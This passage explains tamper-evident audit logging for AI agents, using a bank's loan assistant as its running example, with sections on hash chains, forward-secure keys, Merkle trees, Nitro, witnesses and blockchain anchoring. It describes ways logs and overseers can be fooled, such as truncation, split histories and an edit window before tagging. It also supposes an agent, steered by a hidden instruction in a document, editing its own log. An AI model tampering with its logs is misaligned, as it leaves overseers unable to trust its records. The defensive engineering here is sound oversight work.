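The tool the agent uses can also write the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A credit agency could do this for every credit check. Each receipt is 467 bytes and contains hashes of the request and the answer instead of their text. Receipts for the bank's 1.8 million credit checks over 180 days would total about 840 MB, and a thief who copied them could see little more than which service had signed each one.

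Receipts can't reveal actions that never reached a participating service, and a service could collude with the bank to sign false ones. The operator of the public log could also withhold some receipts when the owner asks for them. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the scheme.

By contrast, a full second record poses a large privacy risk. The one in *Hearsay* took up at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. At that ratio, the bank would have another 156 GB of applicants' financial data to protect. Zhao recommends choosing a second writer for each type of important action, comparing the two records routinely, and limiting the second to the fields needed for the comparison. The bank could start with lists that other companies already keep, such as the credit agency's list of checks and the printing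 company's list of letters, neither of which needs to include anyone's income.

### Matching the records

Suppose the printing company's list has 1,143 refusal letters for 4 March, but the bank's log has 1,140 refusals. If both records use application numbers, a simple search will find the three applicants whose refusals are missing from the log.

The search doesn't show what caused the gap. Zhao works through a similar invented case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account while the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows who sent the fourth email, the auditor can't say whether the agent broke a rule.

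Reviews are harder to check than letters because no outsider has a list of them. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of a phase, to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They regard the problem as unsolved. At the bank, a start marker with no end marker would suggest a crash or an abandoned review. If both are missing, the officer probably didn't review the case, unless the loan-desk software was down at the time.

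When every available record has gaps, an auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them, using a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log recorded 80% of the actions in the first, so it probably recorded about 80% of all actions, which puts the total at about 1,000. Together the logs contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

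The calculation assumes that the two logs fail independently, so the estimate will be too low if one crash stops both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tested the method on AI agents and found that two ordinary activity logs were not enough. The estimated range contained the true figure in only 10 of 277 runs. The missing actions could be counted only with a record of the end state, which at the bank might be the list of loans granted and refused.

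### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

Customers of commercial AI products usually depend on the vendor's log. Microsoft says it records interactions with Copilot automatically. But in July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file for a user without naming the file in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, users could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance. An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have read confidential files through Copilot without the log showing which ones.

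Korman reported the fault on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important", one level below "critical", and completed a fix on 17 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same date for the fix. Microsoft didn't issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers had no update to install. On a 14 August call, it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. He also learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Organisations that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete logs without knowing it.

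A second record might have revealed the gap, but Microsoft's design made one hard to find. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log is meant to show a Copilot event instead of the usual file-access event. This is reasonable, since the person didn't open the file directly, but it left customers with no file-access event to compare with Copilot's. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes other sources of information about Copilot conversations, including compliance records in users' mailboxes. These could help an investigator, but Microsoft's software writes them too.

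Datadog Security Labs found a separate gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Changes to some agent settings produced no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Korman and Datadog's researchers found these gaps by performing an action and then looking for it in the log.

The bank can run the same kind of test without Microsoft's help or anyone's personal data. Each night, it could put a few invented applications through the loan assistant and check that all 20 records appear for each. This would quickly reveal a fault that affects most applications. It would probably miss a fault that drops three refusals out of 10,000, so the bank would still need the printing company's list.

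## How altered records are detected

The printing company's list can reveal a refusal that never reached the bank's log, but it is much less useful for detecting edits to records already in the log. Cryptographers have developed several ways to detect such edits. These methods differ mainly in whom they can catch: an employee with access to the log, an intruder who controls the logging machine, or the bank itself.

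### Hash chains

The simplest method is the hash chain. The bank computes the hash of record i as

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)
```

where m_i is the record, H is the hash function and || means that the bank joins the two pieces end to end. The first record has nothing before it, so the chain starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros.

In this example, the officer who approved a friend's loan later changes the assistant's "46%" to "36%". Four records cover the case. The hashes below are invented and have four characters each so that they are easier to compare.

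| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Rent and repayment take 46% of income (edited to 36%) | a90b | 52d4 |
| 3 | Officer approves the loan | 3f76 | e81a |
| 4 | Letter sent to the applicant | d2c5 | 0b97 |

If the officer changes only the text of record 2, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 52d4, but the log still contains a90b. If the officer replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the auditor gets e81a and the log contains 3f76. The officer can continue this way to the end of the log, which takes three new hashes here. In the bank's full log, a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second could rebuild all 144 GB of the chain in under two and a half minutes.

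The forged chain has no broken links. The only sign of forgery is that it ends in 0b97 instead of d2c5, which only someone who kept the old value can notice. If the bank sent d2c5 to its auditor on the evening of the loan, that value serves as a commitment, and the officer would have to change the auditor's copy as well to hide the forgery. Because each hash depends on everything before it, a single 32-byte commitment can expose a change to any of 36 million records as reliably as a change to one of four.

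If the bank sends a commitment every evening, an officer can rewrite a morning record that afternoon, and nobody outside will hold a hash that conflicts with the new version. Regular commitments help the auditor locate an edit. With 180 daily values, the auditor can recompute the chain and find the first day that doesn't match, but can't tell from the hashes which of that day's 200,000 records changed.

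### Keys that change after every record

Suppose an intruder starts attacking the logging machine at 2.40 p.m. and gains full control at 3 p.m. The log contains 20 minutes of evidence about the attack, but the bank last sent out a commitment the evening before. Tagging each record with an ordinary MAC wouldn't protect that evidence, because the machine has to hold the secret key. The intruder can copy the key, edit the records and compute valid tags for them.

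The solution is to use each key only once. For each record, the machine takes three steps:

1. It computes the record's tag with the current key, K_i.
2. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: K_(i+1) = H(K_i).
3. It erases K_i.

An auditor who has kept the first key safe can compute all the others and check every tag. But an intruder who arrives after record 3 finds only K_4. The intruder can easily compute K_5 from K_4, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function to recover K_2. The intruder therefore can't produce a valid tag for an edited version of record 2, a property called forward integrity.

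In a 1997 technical report, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward integrity for audit logs. They returned to the subject in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001). Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain and encryption in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999).

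In their scheme, the machine encrypts each record, adds it to the hash chain and tags the chain's newest hash instead of the record. One valid tag therefore confirms every earlier record too. The machine derives a separate encryption key for each record from that record's MAC key and then erases both, so an intruder can't read old records either. The bank's auditor could give an applicant the encryption keys for her own 20 records, which would let her read them but not forge any.

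Forward integrity can't protect records written after the intruder takes over the machine at 3 p.m. The intruder then has the current key, can compute all later ones and controls the software that writes the log. As Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will write "whatever the attacker wants it to write". The method is therefore useful only if the machine records signs of the attack before the attack succeeds. The last record before the takeover may also be vulnerable if the intruder arrives after the machine tags that record but before it erases the key used to tag it.

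The method also depends on the machine erasing old keys. If a nightly backup includes the machine's memory, an intruder who finds the backup can compute every key used since. The bank itself could secretly keep the first key and rewrite the whole log years later. If the bank erased its keys properly in March and decided only in May to hide a fault from March, forward integrity would still stop it, but an auditor would find it hard to tell whether the bank had kept a key.

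Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each record to a trusted machine straight away. The bank's servers are nearly always online, so sending records immediately may be simpler, although it creates another full copy to protect. Changing keys are more useful for an AI agent on an employee's laptop, which may be offline for hours.

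Another drawback of MACs is that overseers without the first key must rely on someone who has it to check the tags. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, warn that an attacker can exploit this dependence to delay detection, for example by cutting the connection to the trusted server that holds the key. Their scheme, LogFAS, avoids this by using digital signatures. It requires more preparation and storage, because a central service must generate the keys in advance and the amount of key material on the logging machine grows with the number of records.

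### Trees of hashes

Forward integrity depends on the logging machine working properly until an intruder takes over. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the logger, which stores the records, may cheat even from the start. Programs called clients create the records, and auditors check the logger's work. The design requires a client to be trustworthy only while it submits a record, and at least one auditor to be honest. After every new record, the logger signs a commitment to the whole log, and the client passes the commitment on to auditors.

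At the bank, the harness and the loan-desk software would be clients and the log server would be the logger. This design would help detect an attempt by the bank to alter the log to hide three weeks of wrong refusals, provided that commitments left the bank before it discovered the fault. It doesn't help if the harness submits a false record.

Auditors can ask the logger for two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular record is in the log fixed by a commitment. A consistency proof shows that the log fixed by a later commitment still contains, unchanged, everything fixed by an earlier one. With a hash chain, the logger can provide both only by sending a value for every record in between.

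Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* adds shortcuts to the chain to shorten these proofs. Every second record also links to the record two places back, every fourth to the one four places back, and so on. A proof can then skip most of the log. But Crosby and Wallach point out that the shortcuts create several routes to the same record, and a dishonest logger could make those routes inconsistent. A new auditor would therefore have to receive every record once before relying on the shortcuts.

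Crosby and Wallach's history tree is a Merkle tree that can grow. The logger hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one top hash remains. Crosby and Wallach number records from zero, so their "version 2" log has three records and their "version 6" log has seven. In the diagrams below, r0 is the hash of record 0, h01 is the hash of r0 and r1 together, and a dash marks an empty place.

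```
Version 2                        C2
                          /             \
                      h012-              -
                    /       \
                 h01         h2-
                /   \       /   \
              r0     r1   r2     -

Version 6                        C6
                          /             \
                   h0123                   h456-
                  /     \                 /     \
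               h01       h23           h45       h6-
              /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
            r0    r1  r2    r3      r4    r5  r6     -
```

Suppose that an auditor has the commitment C6 and wants proof that record 2 is in the log. The bank sends record 2 and three hashes: r3, h01 and h456-. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash record 2 to get r2.
2. Hash r2 and r3 together to get h23.
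3. Hash h01 and h23 together to get h0123.
4. Hash h0123 and h456- together, and compare the result with C6.

If the bank had changed "46%" to "36%" in record 2 after issuing C6, r2 would be different, and so would every result above it. To hide the change, the bank would have to find different text with the same hash, which a good hash function makes practically impossible.

The history tree's own proofs are slightly longer because they contain h45 and r6 in place of h456-. h456- will change when record 7 arrives, but h45 and r6 are permanent, so the logger can compute them once, store them and use them in any later proof.

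For a consistency proof, suppose the auditor received C2 on Monday and C6 on Tuesday. The bank sends h01, r2, r3, h45 and r6. The auditor first uses all five to compute the top hash of the version-6 tree and compares it with C6. The auditor then treats every place after record 2 as empty, computes the top hash again from h01 and r2 alone, and compares it with C2.

If both results match, the auditor knows, without reading any of the records, that records 0, 1 and 2 are the same in both versions, because the same h01 and r2 produced both commitments. If the bank had changed record 1 on Monday night, C2 and C6 would require different values of h01, so no proof could satisfy both.

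Auditors need both membership proofs and consistency proofs. The bank could go back to record 2, write a different record 3 and continue from there, signing new commitments. Records on the old and new branches would all have valid membership proofs, but the bank couldn't produce a consistency proof between commitments from the two branches. The auditor still has to get a commitment from each branch, which is difficult if the bank shows different branches to different people.

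### What the proofs cost

Tree proofs are much smaller than hash chain proofs because each level of the tree halves the number of records left to consider. Crosby and Wallach needed a proof of about 3 KB for a randomly chosen event among 80 million. A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million 20-byte hashes, or 800 MB.

The bank's 36 million records would need a tree with 26 levels of hashing, since 25 levels have room for only 33.6 million. A membership proof therefore needs 26 hashes, or 832 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's format uses up to twice as many hashes, so it could need 1,664 bytes. Their proofs were larger, at 3 KB, partly because each hash came with searchable labels such as the time and the name of the machine.

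With the tree, an applicant who wanted to check her 20 records on a phone would need about 17 KB of proofs. With a hash chain, proving even one record would take 576 MB on average. The difference matters less to an audit firm that checks the whole log. It could download a 32-byte hash for each of the 36 million records, about 1.15 GB in total, and check the chain in one pass. A hash chain would probably be good enough for the bank if one auditor did all the checking, but the tree is better if thousands of applicants each want to check a few records.

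Speed is unlikely to be a problem in either case. The bank averages just over two events a second, while Crosby and Wallach added 1,750 a second to the tree on one core of a 2007 desktop computer, signing a commitment for each one. Signing took 83% of the time, and they calculated that the rate would rise to 10,500 events a second if other processors did the signing.

Producing proofs for old records was slower. The prototype produced 8,600 membership proofs a second for recent events in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across a log too large to fit in memory. Even at the slower rate, an auditor who sampled 200 applications, with 20 records each, would have all 4,000 proofs in about two minutes.

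The tree nearly doubled storage in the test, adding 13.6 GB to a 14 GB log, because the events were short lines from university servers. The bank's records are much longer. Two 32-byte hashes per record would add about 2.3 GB to its 144 GB, or less than 2%.

### Deleting the newest records

In a truncation attack, an intruder deletes the end of the log. This may be enough to hide a break-in without editing any records, because the evidence is usually in the newest ones.

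Separate tags on each record are a poor defence against deletion. If the intruder deletes records 3 and 4, records 1 and 2 still have valid tags, and the log looks as if it stopped early. The intruder can't add convincing new records, because the next one would need the erased key K_3. Staff should notice that records have stopped on a system that logs 140 events a minute, but they might miss it on a laptop whose agent runs twice a day.

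Schneier and Kelsey's design marks both ends of the log. The logging machine registers each new log with a trusted machine, so an intruder can't delete the whole file and pretend it never existed. When the log ends, the logging machine writes a closing record and erases the last key. An intruder who cuts the log short afterwards can't create a valid closing record at the new end.

A log that is still growing needs another defence, such as a running tag that combines the tags of all records so far:

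```
T_i = T_(i-1) XOR MAC(K_i, m_i)
```

XOR combines two strings of bits, and applying it again with the same string undoes it. To delete record 4 unnoticed, the intruder must turn T_4 back into T_3 by XORing it with record 4's own tag. The intruder can't compute that tag because the machine has erased K_4.

With a single running tag, an auditor can detect that the log has changed but not where. Saving a copy of the tag every thousand records would narrow the search, but an intruder could then delete everything after one of the saved copies and present that copy as the current tag.

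A history tree has the same weakness if nobody outside holds a recent commitment, because the logger can restore yesterday's version and yesterday's commitment will match it.

### Nitro and the gap before tagging

None of these defences protects a record until the machine tags or hashes it. Many operating-system loggers put new events in a queue and process them slightly later. Researchers have shown that an attacker who gains full control fast enough can change events still in the queue, including those that record the attack.

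Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) designed a system called Nitro to deal with both this gap and truncation. They presented it in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* at CCS, a major computer security conference. Nitro records requests that programs make to Linux, such as opening a file or starting another program. It runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators add small, checked programs without rebuilding the kernel.

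When a program makes a request, Nitro immediately creates a record, adds its tag to a running tag and replaces the key, all before putting the record in a queue. The old key is therefore gone by the time an intruder could reach the queue, as long as the attack takes slightly longer than the tagging. The tagged record can then wait in memory, where an intruder can delete it but can't change it unnoticed.

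Nitro also periodically stores a copy of the running tag, encrypted with a value that it derives from another changing secret and then discards, so the intruder can't decrypt an old tag and pass it off as the current one. The auditor, who knows the starting secrets, can recompute all the tags and find the last stored copy that matches, which shows that every record up to that point is intact.

Earlier systems didn't combine easy location of changes with protection against truncation. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag for every record, which makes changes easier to locate but allows truncation. QuickLog2 keeps only one running tag, which prevents truncation but leaves the auditor unable to tell where the log changed.

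Nitro's developers tested its detection against two known attacks, 20 times each. Nitro detected the altered log every time and correctly identified the records that the attack had left intact. In these tests it stored an encrypted tag for every record, which it doesn't do in normal use, so it would normally locate changes less precisely.

### Losing records under load

Cryptographic work can slow a logger so much that it drops records. Zhao and colleagues measured these losses in seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and a program that mostly read and wrote data.

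| System | Tamper-evident? | Records lost in six of the tests | Records lost while compiling Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 90–98% | 31% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 30–52% | 10% |
| eAudit | No | 0.2–4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.1–2.2% | 0% |

Nitro lost almost no records, while QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98%, a range the paper's introduction attributes to other systems in general. eAudit, which has no cryptographic protection, lost almost as few records as Nitro. eAudit-SEC, which the researchers built by adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, is a more useful comparison. It lost about 35 times as many records as eAudit and had nearly six times the overhead. Since Nitro uses the same cryptography, its advantage over eAudit-SEC must come from the rest of its design.

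Two changes made most of the difference. Nitro gives each processor core its own key and running tag, so 36 cores can tag records without waiting for each other, and it moves records out of memory less often and at better-chosen times. Its records are also much smaller, averaging 24 bytes in the mail-server test, compared with 850 bytes for Linux's standard audit tool.

The researchers measured the extra processor time that logging used, and report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better in everyday work such as web browsing. These figures may somewhat overstate Nitro's advantage, because the researchers chose its buffer settings after trying 1,764 combinations on the same seven stress tests.

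If a system tags a record and then accidentally loses it, the running tag will no longer match the remaining records, just as if an intruder had deleted one. A log that regularly loses 1% of its records under load could therefore produce so many false alarms that staff stop investigating them.

### What carries over to AI logs

Nitro's records show which files and programs an AI agent used, but not what a person asked it or what it answered. A company could use Nitro to protect the operating-system record that the company compares with the harness's log. The company would have to apply the same methods in different software to protect the prompts and outputs.

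The cryptography needs little adaptation for the bank's 4 KB loan records, because encrypted copies, running tags and changing keys work on any data. Nitro's speed matters much less there, since even a slow tagging method would keep up with the bank's log. Speed could matter to a company with thousands of coding agents that each open hundreds of files a minute.

The gap before tagging is a bigger concern. Nitro assumes that an attacker needs time to gain control of the kernel, but a harness is an ordinary program. If an agent can run commands under the same user account as its harness, a malicious instruction hidden in a document might be enough to make the agent edit the log. If the harness also collects records for five seconds before tagging them, the agent can change them during that time without having to defeat any cryptography.

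The bank should therefore tag records in a separate program, under an account the agent can't use. The harness would send each record to that program as soon as the record was complete, and would never hold the key.

Nitro's developers also offer Nitro-R, a version that saves space by dropping repeated events. It removed 88% of the redundant records in the stress tests and about half in everyday work. They recommend the original version for financial systems, and AI logs seem to need the same caution. For example, two identical credit checks within a second could be the only sign that an agent was stuck in a loop, even though they may look redundant.

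### Someone has to run the checks

Even perfect hashes, tags and signatures only produce evidence that a log was changed. They don't prevent the change, and the evidence is useful only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach give an example in which whoever controls the logger knows that nobody will compare one of its commitments with a later one. They can then replace the newest record that the commitment covers and continue the log from there without being detected.

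They conclude that every commitment needs some chance of an audit. Random checks work well against repeated cheating. If an auditor checks one commitment in ten and each alteration conflicts with only one commitment, a logger that makes 50 alterations has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. But an officer who needs only one alteration has a 90% chance of escaping notice.

The bank's auditor has little reason to accept those odds, because it could easily check every daily commitment. Each evening, the auditor's software could request a consistency proof between the previous day's commitment and the new one. The proof would contain at most 52 hashes and take a fraction of a second to check. The auditor would also need to request membership proofs for some records, including old ones, because a consistency proof doesn't show that the bank can still produce the text of those records.

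Deciding who responds when a check fails is harder. The cause might be a faulty disk or a badly restored backup, and finding out could take days. The bank's log team shouldn't make that decision alone, since its members may have caused the problem. The auditor needs to receive the alert directly and have the authority to demand an explanation. If the auditor files d2c5 every evening but never compares it with the log, the officer's edit will go undetected.

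## How a log is kept append-only

A commitment saved outside the bank can prove that someone changed record 2, but it can't restore the text. If the officer also destroyed every backup, nobody may ever learn that the record contained "46%". Keeping a log append-only therefore requires both commitments, which reveal any deletion or replacement to outsiders who compare them, and write-once storage, which makes deletion impossible for a set time.

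### Different histories for different overseers

Suppose the bank notices on 4 March that its assistant is misreading part-time income. The provider needs the real records to find the fault, but the bank doesn't want the regulator to see them. From that day the bank keeps two logs, a real one for the provider and a false one for the regulator that shows every income read correctly.

Both logs only grow, so each passes every consistency proof. The provider and the regulator could check their commitments daily for months without noticing anything. They would discover the deception only by comparing their commitments with each other, which would show two different top hashes for a log of the same length, both signed by the bank.

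Overseers can't all compare notes with each other, especially if they include thousands of applicants. A witness does it for them, in three steps:

1. The bank sends the witness its newest commitment, with a consistency proof from the last commitment that this witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new commitment and stores it in place of the old one.

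Overseers then accept only commitments that enough witnesses have signed. If a witness signed the provider's version at 10 a.m., it can't receive a valid proof that the regulator's version at 11 a.m. extends the one it signed.

Witnessing a log takes little work. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding witnesses to a small public service that looks up encryption keys, which added less than a second of delay. Each witness stores only one commitment per log, so volunteers can afford to run witnesses for free.

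Witnesses also don't need to see any records. This protects applicants' privacy, but Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that a witness will therefore sign for a log full of false records. A small privacy risk remains because a consistency proof sometimes includes the hash of a single record, so the bank should add a random value to each record before hashing it.

Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so any two pairs share at least one witness. If overseers instead accepted three signatures out of ten, the bank could show one history to three witnesses and another to three different ones. Valsorda's remedy is to give the log's monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight overlaps with any group of three.

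The witness in the overlap must also be honest. If two signatures out of three are enough, one corrupt witness could sign both histories while each honest witness saw only one of them. Requiring all three would prevent this, but one broken server could then hold up every commitment. Three out of four seems a better choice for the bank, since it tolerates one witness being either corrupt or offline.

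Contributors to the Sigsum mailing list, which discusses a public logging system, have identified two further gaps. If two overseers have no witnesses in common, the log's owner can still show each overseer and its witnesses a different history. A witness's first signature is also not evidence that the log was unchanged before then, because the witness has no earlier commitment to compare with the current one. The bank should therefore recruit its witnesses before it writes the first record.

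Public witness services are still young. Transparency.dev describes 15 small dedicated devices that volunteers around the world look after, but one Google team operates the network, so they provide less independence than the number suggests. The team's list of witnesses has test and staging versions, but the production version is still in preparation. For now, the bank would probably do better to ask its auditor, its regulator and a consumer organisation to act as witnesses.

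### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates, is the largest working example of public append-only logs. A certificate links a website's address to a cryptographic key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser will generally accept one from any authority it trusts. A criminal who deceives one authority can therefore get a certificate for a bank's address and impersonate the bank.

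To make such certificates visible, an authority first sends a draft of each one to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the draft within a set time, and the authority puts these promises into the final certificate. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) lists six log operators, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt. Another 13 organisations run monitors, which download new entries, check that the logs have only grown and look for suspicious certificates. A bank that uses a monitor can find out when anyone obtains a certificate in its name.

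Browsers enforce the system. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for one valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, reports that Google has since required authorities to start logging every certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026.

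Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also sets rules for log operators. New operators must declare that they are independent of existing ones, and logs of the newest type must add certificates within a minute. Google queries the logs throughout their lifetime and can drop any of them from Chrome at any time.

Strict enforcement also penalises honest mistakes. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, on agwa.name, reports that 16 authorities, all found within one week, had mishandled a move to new logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Visitors to the affected sites could see a warning that their connection was not private.

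Certificate Transparency has no built-in way to catch a log that shows different histories to different people. Kong and colleagues report that researchers have proposed ways for participants to compare what they have seen, but nobody has standardised or deployed them. Google tests whether logs are "consistent from every point of view", but a dishonest operator might answer Google's queries correctly and deceive one chosen victim. Using several logs helps, but a corrupt certificate authority can choose which approved logs to use. Kong and colleagues propose a system in which monitors compare logs and jointly sign what they agree on. Their basic prototype supports 32 monitors and tolerates eight corrupt ones.

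The bank can adopt the signed commitments and independent monitors used for certificate logs, but it can't make its entries public, because only a few people may read loan records. Far fewer people can therefore spot a suspicious entry than in a certificate log, which anyone may read. The bank's log also has no equivalent of the browser. A regulator could fill that role by refusing to accept a record as evidence unless a witnessed commitment covers it.

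### Write-once storage and who can unlock it

Witnesses can't stop the bank from deleting its log. To prevent deletion, the bank can use storage that blocks changes and deletions for a set period. The large cloud companies offer this storage partly to meet US rules on brokers' records. The details of the lock determine who is prevented from changing or deleting the log.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of lock for files in Amazon's cloud. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the file. AWS's web console requests this override automatically, so an administrator who has the permission can delete a locked log by pressing delete. In compliance mode, not even the root user, who has full control of the account, can delete the file or shorten its lock. A separate legal hold has no end date, but any user with the right permission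 can remove it.

Governance mode would therefore stop the loan officer from deleting records, but not a senior administrator or a bank that wanted to hide a fault. Compliance mode would stop all three from deleting individual records.

The lock would not stop the bank from closing its AWS account, which AWS says is the only way to delete a locked file early. AWS keeps the contents for 90 days after closure, during which the customer can reopen the account, and then deletes them. An intruder who stole the root password could also close the account, though the bank would have those 90 days to notice. If the bank stores the account's activity log in the same account, AWS deletes that too. A locked copy in an account that the auditor controls would survive, but the auditor would then hold applicants' data.

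Other providers restrict deletion of the project or account that holds a locked log. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* blocks deletion of the project, but the project's owner can remove that block. Microsoft goes further and refuses to delete a storage account that holds a container with a locked retention policy, according to *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. But if the customer stops paying, Microsoft applies its ordinary contract terms on data retention, so the lock may no longer protect the log.

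AWS locks individual versions of a file, but users can still add newer versions with the same name. An attacker with a stolen access key could therefore upload a forged log under the original's name, or add a marker that makes the file appear deleted. The locked original would remain, but an auditor who requested only the current version would get the forgery or nothing.

Anyone who is allowed to set a lock can also extend it. An intruder, or an engineer who mistypes a date, could extend a six-month lock to 30 years, and in compliance mode nobody could undo it. AWS lets customers set a maximum lock period, and the bank should set one before it locks anything.

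### When a lock preserves the wrong thing

A lock protects whatever the harness wrote, true or false. The wrong income in case A-58213 should stay in the log because it explains the refusal. But if the harness recorded a reply that the assistant never gave, the bank can only add a correction that points to the faulty entry.

Van Pelt (2025) reported in *Retire halloumi2026h2* that a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries of a public certificate log. The operator retired the log and set up a replacement.

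Records that the bank should never have kept are harder to deal with. A fault might copy an applicant's medical letter into the prompt field, and data protection law might require the bank to erase it. In compliance mode, the bank can't erase it until the lock expires. The bank may also be unable to make the letter unreadable by destroying its encryption key. Google Cloud, for example, doesn't let customers destroy the keys it manages for files in a locked bucket before the retention period ends.

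It is probably safest to lock only a small part of each record. The bank could put times, identifiers and salted hashes under a compliance lock of 184 days, enough to cover any six calendar months, and keep the text in storage that allows deletion. If someone deleted a text, its hash would remain and reveal the deletion. However, the bank could still destroy the text of an embarrassing case, and the hash would prove only that something was missing. A governance lock on the text, which only the auditor could remove, would reduce that risk.

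### Anchoring on a public blockchain

Commitments also need to be stored somewhere safe. One option is a public blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single company can rewrite it. Storing a commitment there is called anchoring.

In September 2026, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, described a system that does this for AI agents. The recorder captures each tool call as a structured event, including any policy check and human approval, and adds it to a hash chain. It then groups the events into batches, typically of 100, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. If M_t is the top hash of batch t, the recorder computes

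```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

and sends R_t to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. Each R_t depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch breaks the sequence. The events themselves never go onto the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt their contents and store them elsewhere. To check an event, an overseer needs its record, a membership proof and the anchored value.

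The researchers tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, missing only the edit to the final event, which has no later event to expose it. It detected none of ten alternative histories, because each was internally consistent. The full system detected every edit and every alternative history. The last result follows almost directly from the design, because the test compared each false history with values already on the blockchain.

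With the security features, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. These figures don't include the time the blockchain needs to accept the transaction. Even a 30-millisecond delay would be negligible for a loan assistant, whose model probably takes seconds to answer.

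The cost of anchoring a log depends on the blockchain. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Real prices vary widely, so the ratio between the two costs is more informative than either figure.

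A blockchain also doesn't remove all need for trust. The bank could anchor one history under one address and a second under another, and nothing on the blockchain would conflict, so overseers must know which address is the bank's. They also still depend on the bank, or on someone else with a copy, for the records, because without them the anchor proves only that a log existed.

### One hash an hour

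Suppose the bank issues a commitment every hour. It sends out 24 hashes a day, or 768 bytes, plus signatures, and no applicant data leaves the bank. With 200,000 events a day, about 8,300 records accumulate between commitments on average, and somebody inside the bank could rewrite those without contradicting anything held outside. Busier hours would expose more records, an average of 20,000 an hour if all applications arrived within ten hours.

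Officer 117 refused the loan in case A-58213 at 10.02 a.m. An officer who wanted to change that record would have 58 minutes before the 11 a.m. commitment fixed its contents. The table compares shorter and longer intervals between commitments, using the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

| Interval | Commitments a day | Records exposed, on average | Daily cost on Ethereum | Daily cost on the cheaper network |
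|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 200,000 | $7 | Under 1 cent |
| One hour | 24 | 8,300 | $165 | 6 cents |
| One minute | 1,440 | 140 | $9,900 | $3.30 |

Hourly commitments seem adequate against a bank that discovers a fault weeks later, since by then it would be too late to rewrite the relevant records. They are weaker against an officer who regrets a decision within minutes. Committing every minute costs little on the cheaper network, or with a witness that charges nothing.

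The bank might also delay a commitment to give itself time to edit the morning's records, and claim, for example, that its connection had failed. Whoever receives the hashes should therefore raise an alert when one is late.

A timestamping service is a simpler alternative to a blockchain. The bank sends the service a hash of its log, and the service returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. This prevents the bank from writing a log in May and claiming it dates from March. But the service doesn't compare each hash with earlier ones, so a bank that prepared two versions of the log in March could get valid timestamps for both.

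A regulator that stored one hash an hour would do better, particularly if it also acted as a witness by checking a consistency proof each time. Even for 1,000 banks, it would store less than 1 MB of hashes a day. It would learn nothing about applicants, and both the bank and the applicants already have to accept its authority. The main risks are that the regulator loses its copy or colludes with the bank, which is a reason to have other witnesses too.

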